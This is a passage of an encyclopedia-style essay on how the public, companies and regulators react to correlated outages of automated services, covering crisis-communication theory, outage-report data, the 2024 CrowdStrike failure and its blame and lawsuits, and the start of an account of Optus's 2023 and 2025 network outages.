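# Public and institutional reactions to large correlated outages of automated services

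## What a correlated outage is and how reactions to it are studied

A correlated outage is the failure of many services or organisations in the same period because they share a cause or a dependency. The idea comes from engineering. *The Computer System Trail* (2026), a guide to computer systems, defines correlated failures as failures at several points with one root cause. One of its examples is a batch of hard drives with a manufacturing defect, which fail together even when they are in separate buildings.

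Outages of this kind now reach well beyond the computer industry. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers in airports, banks and doctors' surgeries around the world. In April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power. That autumn, failures at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cloudflare, which many other companies' websites depend on, made many apps unavailable. AI providers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that run AI models for others to use over the internet, also have outages. Each time, people look for a cause, pass on rumours and improvise, while companies and governments explain, apologise and investigate.

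### Local faults, attacks and coincidences

A correlated outage disables a service and its alternatives at the same time, and sometimes also the means of finding out what has happened. A local fault, by contrast, affects only one organisation. If a single bank's database breaks, its customers lose service, but shops still take other banks' cards and people know whom to call.

The word "cyberattack" describes the intent behind a failure, not how widely it spreads. An attacker can cause a correlated outage, but so can an engineer who mistypes a setting, and the two look the same to users. When the US mobile carrier T-Mobile had a large failure on 15 June 2020, customers of Verizon and AT&T also reported trouble, and a rumour spread that attackers were flooding the networks with traffic. Boing Boing (2020) found no credible report of an attack. AT&T's network was running normally, and the company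 suggested that some of its customers could not reach people on other carriers.

Failures can also coincide by chance. On 29 September 2026, the music service Spotify and Anthropic's chatbot Claude both went down for US users. The News International's *Spotify and Anthropic's Claude go down for thousands of US users* (2026) described tens of thousands of complaints arriving together. This was a simultaneous outage, meaning that the failures overlapped in time, whether or not anyone has shown a shared cause. Downdetector, the website where most of those complaints appear, tracks more than 14,000 services, according to a description published by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. With that many services, two well-known ones will occasionally fail on the same afternoon.

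Settling the matter requires a post-incident report, in which a provider or an investigator explains what failed and why. Often no report is published, or the report doesn't give the cause. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a study of failures in web, cloud and gaming services, excluded 122 outages, about 46 per cent of the total, from one analysis because they had no reported root cause.

Engineers use a narrower term, common-cause failure, for the case that worries them most, in which one fault disables several components meant to back each other up. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines such events more loosely, as multiple failures of components from shared root causes, and *Technical Note*, an article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, notes that the term has no standard definition. University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* points out that a classical reliability model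 can badly underestimate risk when the spares share a hidden single point of failure. Similarly, the value of a second supplier as a fallback, another way of doing the task while the service is down, depends on how independently the two suppliers fail.

### How failures become shared

The most obvious cause of a correlated outage is a shared supplier. Thousands of organisations rent computing from the same cloud company, and when it fails, their services fail too. Many of these suppliers are obscure. The anthropologist A.R.E. Taylor, writing for 4S, a scholarly society for the social study of science, observed that most people had never heard of CrowdStrike before its update failed, and listed Akamai, Fastly and Cloudflare among other little-known firms on which the internet runs. Concentration risk arises when many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026),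 a paper on financial regulation, argues that AI models bring the same problem, because each firm makes a sensible choice of model but the sector ends up with a dependency that no single firm can see or remove alone. This is why Britain has a regime for critical third parties, which lets regulators directly oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten a whole sector.

Whether a failure is local or shared affects insurers financially. An insurer normally pays for one client's loss out of the premiums of many clients who had none. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) warns that a massive cloud failure threatens that arrangement, because many policyholders who rely on the same service can file claims at once.

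A shared software update can cause an outage even when the supplier's own systems are working normally, unlike an outage in which the supplier itself stops. The supplier sends a faulty change to its customers' machines, and the machines break. Withdrawing the update does not always fix them. CrowdStrike's customers had to restart computers in a special mode and remove the faulty file, in some cases after as many as fifteen restarts. In July 2021 an update at Akamai disrupted UPS, AT&T, Airbnb and the PlayStation Network, which have little in common except that they used Akamai. Changes to settings can also cause outages, and *Cloud Uptime Archive* found that configuration errors caused more cloud failures than anything else.

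Shared networks and shared power are another source of correlated outages. Taylor cites the power failure at a British Airways data centre in May 2017, which led to more than 600 cancelled flights at an estimated cost of £58 million. That failure was in one company's building, but when a regional grid or a national telephone network fails, every organisation on it loses power or telephone service at the same time, including those that would normally help.

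The last way an outage can spread is through users. When a popular service fails, its users may switch to a rival within minutes. If enough of them do, the rival fails too, because its systems were built for its ordinary traffic. This can happen even when the two companies share no supplier. *Cloud Uptime Archive* ranks overload second among causes of outages, but it is hard to prove that users leaving another service produced the overload. A hidden shared supplier could also make one service fail soon after another, and only traffic data from the companies can distinguish the two explanations.

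### Blame, communication and disorder

Three kinds of reaction recur in these outages. Blame attribution is how people and institutions decide who is responsible for a failure, and to what extent. Communication covers what providers and authorities tell the public, how soon and by what means, including the wording of status pages, where providers report whether their services are working. Disorder covers rumours, hoarding, traffic jams and crime, as well as the much more common response of managing without the service. The Iberian blackout offers some evidence on whether crowds panic at all.

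The most widely used framework for studying blame and communication is situational crisis communication theory, developed by the communication scholar Timothy Coombs. It builds on attribution theory, a psychological account of how people explain events. People look for causes, especially when something bad happens suddenly, and hold either the organisation or the circumstances responsible. If they blame the organisation, they get angry. According to Coombs's summary of the research in *Crisis Management and Communications*, the organisation's reputation also falls, and people criticise it to others and become less willing to buy from it.

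How much blame people assign depends first on what type of crisis they think has occurred. Coombs sorts crisis types into three groups and recommends a kind of reply for each. Denying means saying that there is no crisis or that the organisation has no part in it. Diminishing means saying that the harm is smaller than people think or that the organisation could not control what happened. Rebuilding means compensating people or apologising.

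| Type of crisis, as people see it | Examples | Responsibility people assign | Reply Coombs recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Natural disaster, tampering by an outsider, false rumour | Minimal | Information and concern; deny a rumour |
| Accident | Equipment or technology fails | Low | Diminish |
| Preventable | Human error, misconduct by managers | Strong | Rebuild |

A manager using the theory identifies the type of crisis, then checks whether the organisation has had similar crises or already had a bad reputation. Coombs's 2007 guidelines recommend the diminishing reply only for accidents at organisations with neither problem. With either, people judge an accident much as they would a preventable crisis, so the guidelines recommend a rebuilding reply. They also advise against mixing denial with the other replies, because apologising for something contradicts the claim that it did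 not happen.

In the lecture slides *How Theory Informs Practice*, Coombs (2013) says an organisation in a crisis should first tell people how to stay safe, then help them cope by expressing sympathy and explaining what is being done, and only then protect its reputation. He advises making a first statement within an hour, before other people fill the information vacuum. He also cites repeated findings that the same crisis does less damage when the organisation is the first to report it. In one experiment by Claeys and Cauberghe, the type of response made no further difference to the organisation's reputation once it had disclosed the trouble itself.

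The responses to the failure of Verizon's mobile network on 14 January 2026 fit several categories in this scheme. Alerts in New York and other cities gave safety information. They warned that emergency calls might not go through and, as Fortune's *If your phone is on SOS (and you can see this)* (2026) reported, told residents to try a landline or another carrier's phone, or to walk to a police or fire station. Verizon expressed sympathy, saying that it understood the effect on people's day. The next morning it attributed the failure to a "software issue", conceded that it had fallen short of its own standards and, according to Bloomberg's *Verizon Issues $20 Credits to Customers Affected by Outage* (2026), offered affected customers $20 each. The stated cause would make the outage an accident, but the admission and the offer of money are rebuilding responses, which the scheme matches to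 preventable crises.

Perhaps Verizon expected its customers to see it that way. The theory's line between technical and human error is hard to draw for software, because software failures come from what people write or release. Analysts quoted in PhoneArena's *FCC is probing Verizon and wants your input* suspected a failed update. "A software issue" and "an engineer released a bad update" could describe the same event, but Coombs's scheme assigns them quite different amounts of blame, so companies have a reason to choose the vaguer description.

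Correlated outages are also hard to fit into the theory because Coombs mostly has in mind one organisation facing its public. A correlated outage involves a chain of them: the supplier that failed, the airline that bought from it, and the regulator that allowed so many airlines to do so. Passengers may well see the airline both as a victim of its supplier and as having made a preventable mistake by having no fallback. If the airline truthfully names the supplier, it comes close to what Coombs's list calls scapegoating, blaming someone outside the organisation, which his slides say never to do.

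The evidence is also stronger for one half of the theory than for the other. Ma and Zhan (2016), in *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*, pooled 35 investigations from 24 studies. The more responsibility people assigned to an organisation, the lower they rated its reputation, with a correlation of −0.54. The correlation between a well-matched reply and reputation was only 0.23. Squaring these correlations shows that responsibility is associated with about 29 per cent of the variation in reputation, and the reply with about 5 per cent. The theory is therefore a fair guide to whom people will blame, but a much weaker guide to how a company can respond through its choice of words. Results also varied with the crisis story that researchers gave participants to read, so they should be applied to real outages with caution.

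### What the evidence can bear

News stories about outages rely heavily on outage reports, the complaints that users submit to trackers such as Downdetector. According to its help text, *How does Downdetector determine if there's an incident?*, the site declares an incident only when the number of reports for a service is well above the past year's average for that time of day. It counts one report per user for each company and also gathers signs of trouble from social media. This method is quick and good at showing when a disturbance began, but it cannot identify the cause and does not count the people affected.

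Estimates of how many people the Verizon outage affected varied widely. Reports peaked at about 177,000 in the early afternoon. A Virginia Department of Health notice, *Nationwide Verizon Outage* (2026), then said that "approximately 177,000 users" were affected, which appears to be the same figure with reports relabelled as users. Downdetector received more than 2.3 million reports over the whole day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by 'Software Issue'*. Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the Homeland Security Committee in the US House of Representatives, demanded a briefing in a letter, Garbarino (2026), that cited both "tens of thousands of customers" and the 2.3 million reports in one sentence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, referred to millions of customers. The analyst Roger Entner estimated that 1.5 million of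 Verizon's 90 million customers lost service. If Entner is right, reports outnumbered the customers who lost service, and some must have come from people whose own phones worked, perhaps because they were trying to call someone on Verizon.

Users can also report the wrong company. At 12:45 pm on 29 October 2025, Downdetector showed 6,025 reports against AWS, compared with the usual 8. AWS was working, but Microsoft's rival cloud, Azure, had failed and taken down some services that used both. *Amazon Denies That AWS Just Went Down Again After Mass Layoffs* (Wilkins, 2025) attributes the mistake to AWS's large outage the week before and its recent redundancies, which had made people quick to blame it. The spike is fairly good evidence of whom users held responsible, though it was useless for locating the fault.

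Providers emphasize such errors. AWS told The National (2025) that its own dashboard was the only accurate source on the internet, and Verizon has complained on its website that faulty handsets and slow traffic generate false reports. Both companies have an interest in saying so, and a status page shows what the provider has decided to admit. Trackers can also fail. IsDown's *Downdetector.com, API and Explorer* (2025) recorded that the Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025 degraded Downdetector, which would have measured it.

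Samples of social media posts preserve what people said before they knew the official explanation, which makes them the best record of early rumour. But only a minority of people post. Coombs describes a model that divides the public into influential creators of posts, followers who read them, and inactive people who hear the news from followers or the press. A sample of posts mostly captures the creators. Entner thought the Verizon outage seemed bigger than it was because it hit vocal and influential people on the East Coast.

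A poll of a properly drawn sample includes the majority who don't comment publicly, and can estimate the percentage of people who blame the supplier or went without cash. Polls are usually taken days or weeks after the outage, when respondents have read the coverage and may remember its explanation as their own. Interviews and diaries give the detail that polls lack. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries that knowledge workers kept while they did without chatbots. Such a study can follow a person from irritation to a workaround, but it can't measure how many others would do the same.

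Official inquiries can obtain internal logs and call records that outsiders cannot see, but they move slowly and focus mostly on existing legal duties. In *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026), issued two weeks after the Verizon outage, the FCC asked how customers had learnt of the outage, whether Verizon's messages were timely and effective, and whether anyone was harmed because they could not reach emergency services. These questions are unusually close to a social scientist's concerns. Anyone could answer by email, so the replies will over-represent people with a grievance or a bad experience.

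None of these sources shows what would have happened without the outage. To estimate that, researchers look for a natural experiment, an outside event that cuts off some people but not others like them, much as random assignment would. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was one. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared the work of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other countries, before and after the ban, on the code-sharing site GitHub. As a check, it repeated the comparison for two weeks in April 2022, when there was no ban. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists the weak points: the ban was short, some of the programmers may never have used ChatGPT, and others could get around the block with software that disguises their location. A ban also differs from an outage in ways that matter for blame, since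 everyone knew who had imposed this one and rival services kept working.

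## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and the chain of blame

CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 crashed millions of Windows computers. The company published a detailed account within three weeks, so nobody seriously disputes the technical cause, but people have argued ever since about who was responsible. Some blamed CrowdStrike and others blamed Microsoft. Microsoft pointed to the European Union, and both companies pointed to customers who were slow to recover.

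### How one file crashed millions of computers

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, runs on each of a customer's computers and watches for signs of attack. The company releases new versions of the program from time to time, and between releases it sends out small files describing suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. The update of 19 July was one of these files, called Channel File 291.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a feature the company added in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 items to check, but the code supplied only 20. This caused no problems for months because every file the company sent out accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never had to look it up. The July file was the first to require a particular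 value for that item. When Falcon tried to read it, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed.

When this error occurs in an ordinary program, usually only that program closes. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error halts the whole computer and brings up the Windows error screen known as the "blue screen of death". Security companies put software in the kernel because it can monitor everything that happens on a machine from there and block malicious programs before they run.

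*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025), an account of the outage at one American hospital group, reports that CrowdStrike sent the file out at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27. Computers that had already received the bad file stayed broken because Falcon's kernel component loads very early at startup, to catch malware that also starts early. A crashed machine would restart, load Falcon, read the bad file and crash again, often before it could connect to the network and download the corrected one. Anyone who came to remove the file by hand might also need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted.

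Restarting a device sometimes fixed it, if the corrected file finished downloading before the next crash. Dennis and colleagues describe the outage at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina, where 8,647 crashes affected about 60 per cent of some 14,500 devices. A restart fixed most of them once the corrected file was available, but staff had to repair 729 by hand.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because so many companies that run critical services use CrowdStrike. By CrowdStrike's count, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon were online again by 29 July.

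### Flights, emergency calls and hospitals

Airlines around the world cancelled about 5,000 flights on the first day, 4 to 5 per cent of those scheduled. Most carriers were close to normal within a few days, but Delta Air Lines took longer. It cancelled about 7,000 flights and delayed more than 10,000 over five days, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) described passengers going from gate to gate looking for a seat and sleeping on airport floors.

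Emergency services lost some of their telephone and dispatch systems. Alaska's state troopers warned that many 911 centres were not working correctly and published alternative numbers, while operators in New Hampshire could for a time see incoming calls but not answer them. In England, the failure of a widely used records system left many family doctors unable to see patients' notes or book appointments. The London Ambulance Service reported 4,500 emergency calls, but the outage can't explain the figure alone, because the temperature reached 31°C that day and heat also increases calls.

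The best numbers on hospitals come from Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (*JAMA Network Open*). The researchers, at the University of California, San Diego, already had a system for detecting ransomware attacks on hospitals by checking whether the hospitals' computers responded over the internet. They covered hospitals that used a records system from the company Epic. Every three hours they probed the hospitals' internet addresses, and every two and a half hours they contacted the connection points through which other programs request patient records. They counted a network as down when the number of responding addresses fell at least two standard deviations below its level over the previous two weeks.

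Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759, or 34 per cent, showed a disruption immediately after the update. The record-sharing connections failed about 6 times a day in the two weeks before the update, 128 times on 19 July, and about 10 times a day in the two weeks after. Four researchers manually classified 1,098 disrupted services by function. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring, medical imaging and staff access to records, 169 as supporting hospital operations, and 58 as supporting research. The remaining 631 were irrelevant to care or could not be identified.

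Tully and colleagues report that 321 services (58.1 per cent) recovered within six hours and 43 (7.8 per cent) were down for more than 48, figures that the journal corrected in *Errors in Results* (2025). These figures probably count hospitals rather than services, because the percentages fit a total of 553, the number of hospitals that the address probes flagged, and not the total of 1,098 services.

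A CrowdStrike spokesperson called the study "junk science" in Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*, saying the researchers had not checked whether the disrupted systems ran Windows or Falcon and had ignored an unrelated failure of Microsoft's cloud, Azure, at about the same time. Both are fair criticisms of the exact total, because the study shows that many hospital systems stopped responding together on the day of the outage but can't identify the cause of each failure. But they do not explain the jump from 6 failures a day to 128. The method could also miss disruptions, since services behind firewalls or in the cloud are hard to measure from outside. The study did not look at whether any patients were harmed. ECU Health's records system stayed up throughout, partly because the update arrived after midnight, when few of its servers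 were in use. Nurses whose workstations had crashed could still give medication using mobile phones that the group had recently handed out.

### CrowdStrike's tests and Microsoft's kernel

The case against CrowdStrike rests largely on the company's own report. The automated tests of the new feature always allowed any value for the 21st item, so they could not expose the miscount. The program that checked each file before release was written as if Falcon would receive 21 items, so it passed the bad file. Nobody ran the new file through the part of Falcon that would read it. CrowdStrike then sent it to everyone at once, although software companies commonly send a change to a small group of machines first to see whether they break.

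CrowdStrike attributes the crash to a "confluence of these issues". That is accurate, since the miscount alone had been harmless for months, but it is generous to the company. Running the file on a test machine would have revealed the fault, and a staged release would have confined it to a small number of customers. CrowdStrike's earlier note, *Technical Details*, mentioned only a "logic flaw". The fuller report comes much closer to describing human error, which Coombs's theory counts as preventable.

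The report is also relevant to whether customers should have protected themselves. Until July 2024 they had little control over when these small files arrived, so a customer who carefully tested every new version of Falcon would have received Channel File 291 at the same time as one who tested none. CrowdStrike later gave customers control over the timing as one of its remedies.

Even so, many people blamed Microsoft first. Millions of workers and travellers saw a Windows error screen, few of them had heard of CrowdStrike, and the Azure failure had begun only hours earlier, so "Microsoft outage" was a natural description. Microsoft replied that this "was not a Microsoft incident", which was correct in that the faulty file came from CrowdStrike.

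A better criticism of Microsoft is that its operating system allowed another company's mistake to stop the whole computer. Computer Weekly's *Why is CrowdStrike allowed to run in the Windows kernel?* pointed out that Apple's computers give security products the information they need through a separate interface, so those products do not have to run in the kernel, the core of the system. Falcon had passed Microsoft's testing programme for kernel software, but the tests used the small files current at the time and could not cover one that CrowdStrike would write months later. Microsoft's design did not cause the error, but it made the crash much worse than necessary. Computer Weekly also reported that some Linux servers running CrowdStrike's software had suffered a similar problem that April, which commentators took as a sign of poor quality control at CrowdStrike.

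### The European undertaking of 2009

Microsoft blamed European regulators. *Microsoft blames Europe for Windows access that allowed CrowdStrike meltdown* quotes a passage from the Wall Street Journal in which a Microsoft spokesperson said the company could not close off Windows, as Apple does with its own operating system, because of an understanding with the European Commission. In 2009, after a complaint, Microsoft had agreed to give makers of security software the same access to Windows that its own products have.

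Some people outside Microsoft took the argument seriously. The Internet Governance Project (2024), a research group, wrote that public policy had contributed to the outage and described a trade-off between compulsory openness and security. David Plummer, a former Windows developer, cited unnamed people at Microsoft who said that the company had worked on an advanced interface for security products and that the 2009 agreement had in effect blocked it.

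The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that Microsoft was free to adapt its security arrangements within competition law, that the outage was not limited to the EU, and that Microsoft had not raised a security concern with the Commission before or after the outage. Stieffatre, in *Microsoft blames European legislation for global computer blackout*, also reported the argument that competition between suppliers makes computer systems more resilient, because one supplier's breakdown then does not affect every consumer. Crofts and Hirst (2024) reported that the EU's top competition enforcer was still denying responsibility in September.

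The Commission's point about geography is weak, since Microsoft sells much the same Windows everywhere. Its point about Microsoft's silence is stronger, because Microsoft had fifteen years to speak up if the agreement had created a known danger.

The main problem with Microsoft's defence is that the agreement required equal access, not access to the kernel. Microsoft could have moved every security product out of the kernel, as long as it moved its own too. The agreement ruled out keeping its own product inside while shutting rivals out, which would have suited Microsoft best. Ian Brown, a consultant on internet regulation, argued that kernel software on critical systems needs very careful testing and control, but that a company with a monopoly should not have the final say on controls that affect competition.

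Microsoft's later conduct supports the critics, because it was able to start work on moving security products out of the Windows kernel without any change to the 2009 agreement. It met with security companies in September 2024, and *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) set out a new platform on which their products could run outside the kernel. CrowdStrike and its rival Bitdefender both took part, and Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, called the collaboration unprecedented. But the work was technically difficult. In August 2024 CrowdStrike wrote that Windows needed significant work before a strong security product could operate without the kernel, so an earlier start might not have produced a finished alternative by July 2024.

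### Why Delta took five days

Delta put its losses at about $500 million and blamed its suppliers. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the airline relied on Windows more than its competitors did, and that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. According to Fortune (2024), Bastian complained that CrowdStrike had offered nothing beyond free consulting advice. CrowdStrike replied that its chief executive, George Kurtz, had contacted Bastian personally to offer help and heard nothing back. Microsoft's lawyers said in a letter that Delta had turned down free help and had apparently not modernised its systems as other airlines had. Delta said it had invested billions of dollars in its systems.

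The comparison with other airlines counts against Delta. United received the same faulty file and cancelled about 1,500 flights, roughly a fifth of Delta's total. Bastian's explanation that Delta had more Windows machines to repair may account for part of the gap. Delta also lost track of its crews when the software that assigns them to flights could not keep up with the changes, and it could not fly working aircraft without knowing where its pilots were. It seems fair to hold CrowdStrike responsible for the first day's disruption and to ask whether Delta's own arrangements caused much of what followed, though no investigator has published an answer.

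The US transport department classified the disruption as "controllable" by Delta, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*. That classification affects whether stranded passengers are owed the meals and hotel rooms that airlines have promised, but it does not settle the dispute between Delta and CrowdStrike.

### A statement without an apology

Kurtz's first public statement was a post on X on the morning of 19 July. He wrote that CrowdStrike was working with customers affected by "a defect found in a single content update for Windows hosts", that this was not a cyberattack, and that the company had isolated the problem and deployed a fix. The post contained no apology, which infuriated many people who replied.

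Some of the post was useful, because people needed to know quickly that they were not under attack, which would have called for a different and more frightening response. At ECU Health, some staff who had been reading social media feared an attack. Dennis and colleagues describe how employees with both clinical and computing knowledge went round the wards, repaired machines and explained that a faulty update was the cause. By lunchtime the hospitals were also warning staff about scammers who might pose as computer technicians to gain access to their machines.

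The rest of the post was badly judged. CrowdStrike had corrected the file, so "a fix has been deployed" was true, but it meant little to a technician facing several hundred computers that crashed before they could receive it. The post was also written the way an engineer would report a fault to other engineers, though its readers included passengers and patients who had never bought anything from CrowdStrike.

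Kurtz apologised on NBC's *Today* programme within hours, saying the company was "deeply sorry" for the effect on customers, travellers and anyone else involved. He repeated the apology in a letter to customers. Three days later Shawn Henry, the company's chief security officer, wrote on LinkedIn, "We failed you." He said the trust the company had built "in drips" over years had been lost "in buckets" within hours. Henry named the people who had been let down and accepted the failure as the company's own, which Kurtz's first statement had avoided.

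The company then undercut the effect by sending $10 Uber Eats vouchers to partners who had helped with the repairs, a sum that looked insulting beside a weekend of unpaid work. Some of the vouchers did not work because Uber had flagged the unusual number of claims as possible fraud. On 6 August CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), which accompanied the full technical report, said, "We apologize unreservedly." A few days later the company's president, Michael Sentonas, collected a mock award for the year's most epic failure at a hackers' conference in Las Vegas and told the audience that it was important to own up when you do things "horribly wrong".

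Gizmodo reported that a Georgia judge later quoted Sentonas's admission in the ruling on whether Delta's lawsuit could go ahead. Lawyers often tell companies not to apologise because their words can be used against them in court. But the remark added little to what CrowdStrike had already published about its missing tests, and silence probably wouldn't have kept the case out of court.

### Congress and the transport department

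Within days of the outage, the US House Homeland Security Committee asked Kurtz to testify. The company instead sent Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, who appeared before the cybersecurity subcommittee on 24 September 2024. Meyers apologised, explained the mismatch and described the new staged releases. When asked, he said that artificial intelligence had not been responsible for sending out the file. Members also asked whether security software belonged in the kernel at all, and Meyers said it needed to be there to detect and stop attacks.

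The questioning was fairly gentle, and Congress passed no law in response. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the federal panel set up to examine major incidents, never published a review of the outage, so the only detailed public account of CrowdStrike's failings is CrowdStrike's own.

Pete Buttigieg, then transport secretary, opened the transport department's inquiry into Delta in July 2024 to find out why the airline had recovered more slowly than others and to examine its treatment of passengers, including reports of children stranded alone. The department decided in November 2025 to close the inquiry without a penalty, but the public learnt of the decision only on 15 June 2026, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. A spokesperson said that passengers had received prompt refunds and adequate help with baggage.

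This clears Delta less than its grateful statement implied. The department's explanation covered customer service but not the slow recovery. By then a new administration was also cancelling penalties against airlines more generally. In December 2025, it waived an $11 million fine on Southwest Airlines for a similar collapse in 2022. A federal judge had already ruled in May 2025 that Delta must face a lawsuit from passengers who said it had refused them full refunds.

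### Who has sued whom

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024, and CrowdStrike sued Delta in return. Delta alleged gross negligence. It also alleged computer trespass, arguing that CrowdStrike had put the file on Delta's machines without permission. CrowdStrike said Delta was trying to shift the blame for its slow recovery away from its own outdated systems.

The claim of gross negligence matters because suppliers of security software usually limit their liability by contract, and such limits generally do not protect a company that was grossly negligent. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects that under its contract, Delta will recover only single-digit millions of dollars even if it wins, against the $500 million it says it lost. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and security executive quoted by Security Management, thought the claim a long shot on the public evidence but said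 that evidence at trial could change that.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta try to prove gross negligence. Press reports disagreed about who had won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) presented the ruling as a success for the airline, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasized the claims no longer in the case. Ellerbe had narrowed the fraud claim, and Delta had already withdrawn others, such as product liability. Reuters' reading is better because the gross negligence claim is the one that could overcome the limit on damages. The dispute was still in litigation in June 2026, when its status was last reported.

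Passengers have had more trouble suing CrowdStrike than suing Delta. A federal court dismissed their class action against CrowdStrike in June 2025 because US law bars state-law claims related to airline services. In a passage CrowdStrike quoted when it announced the result, the court held that passengers cannot avoid that rule by suing the supplier instead of the airline. A year later, however, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution listed passenger suits against both CrowdStrike and Delta as pending. If the ruling holds, stranded passengers can claim only from the airline, and it is up to the airline to recover the money from its supplier.

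Shareholders also sued, alleging that CrowdStrike had misled them about how well it tested its software. Other investors sued its directors and officers on the company's behalf. According to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, courts paused several of these suits in July and August 2025 until the main shareholder case ends. Insider Monkey's *CrowdStrike (CRWD) is Clearing Hurdles. Can its Financial Momentum Do the Rest?* reported that the US Justice Department ended an examination of the company on 25 September 2026. CrowdStrike had earlier disclosed that federal officials were asking about its accounting for certain deals and about the outage, so the examination may have covered both.

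The dispute also involves insurers. United Airlines was insured against computer failures by eight companies, each responsible for a share of the loss. It says seven paid and the eighth, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million share. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reported in July that the airline was suing.

### What happened to CrowdStrike

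Investors drove CrowdStrike's shares down by more than a third, from about $343 at the close on the day before the outage to below $220 two weeks later. The shares had recovered the loss by early 2025. In November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. put the company's value at about $235 billion, nearly three times its value of roughly $83 billion before the outage.

Few customers left. In the quarter after the outage, CrowdStrike said it had kept 97 per cent of its subscription revenue from existing customers. New business suffered more, with the company adding about $153 million of annual subscription revenue that quarter, compared with $223 million a year earlier. It also gave many customers extra products or time at no charge. Growth then returned, and annual subscription revenue reached $6.26 billion at the end of October 2026, up 27 per cent in a year, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to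 acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026).

The free products and the difficulty of switching are at least as likely as the apologies to explain why customers stayed with CrowdStrike. Replacing security software on tens of thousands of computers is slow and risky, and Falcon had failed by crashing machines, not by letting attackers in. Two years later, CrowdStrike (2026) still listed costs from the "July 19 Incident" separately in its results, though they had long since stopped threatening the business.

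CrowdStrike is now set to become a larger shared supplier than it was in 2024. That November filing covers its planned purchase of Zscaler, whose service inspects large organisations' internet traffic as it passes through Zscaler's data centres. If competition regulators approve the deal, some customers will depend on CrowdStrike for both the software that guards their computers and the connection those computers use.

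## The Optus outages of 2023 and 2025 and the failure to warn

CrowdStrike told the public within hours what had broken. Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, was much slower in both of its outages. On 8 November 2023 its whole network stopped for most of a day, and the company said very little in the first few hours. On 18 September 2025 an upgrade blocked calls to Australia's emergency number, 000 (Triple Zero). Other calls still worked, and Optus took more than 13 hours to notice the problem, although customers had phoned to report it. Before this second failure, two inquiries had examined the first and the government had promised reforms, so the second is a test of what had changed.

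### How the network failed in 2023

The outage began at 4.05 am, during an upgrade to an internet exchange run by Optus's Singaporean parent company, Singtel. Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, gives Optus's explanation that, with one link out of use for the upgrade, routing information (the lists that tell a network where to send traffic) reached Optus through another link with a different configuration. The change spread through the network and pushed about 90 routers past a preset safety limit, so they disconnected themselves. The routers were meant to back one another up, but the same change disconnected them all, which made this a common-cause failure. Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, then the chief executive, told senators that Optus had not foreseen this risk and that its team had not known about the failsafe.

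Engineers had to restart about 100 devices at 14 locations, and service was back for 99 per cent of customers by 4 pm. The outage affected about 10.2 million subscribers and 400,000 small businesses. About half of the payment terminals could not switch to another network. Melbourne's trains stopped for an hour because drivers could not talk to the control centre.

Emergency calls should still have gone through, because an Australian mobile phone that cannot find its own network is supposed to "camp on" to a competitor's network and make the call from there. But some of Optus's 3G towers kept transmitting after the core of the network had failed. Phones within range of those towers detected an Optus signal and did not look for another network, even though the towers could not carry a call. A company can prevent this by switching off, or "wilting", its towers when the core fails. Optus's 4G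 and 5G towers had done this automatically.

Optus told the senators on 17 November that 228 emergency calls had failed and that it had checked on every caller and found them all "okay". In January 2024 it raised the number to at least 2,697, which meant its checks had covered fewer than a tenth of the failed calls. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*, an employee had searched the company's records with the wrong setting, and Optus had used the resulting list to decide whom to check on.

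### Why silence became the main complaint

Optus issued its first statement at 6.33 am, almost two and a half hours into the outage. It mentioned "an issue that may be impacting some" customers and told them they could still call 000. Coombs advises companies to begin with safety instructions. Optus included one, but it was wrong for many customers. At 7.02 Optus told the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), that the outage was affecting emergency calls.

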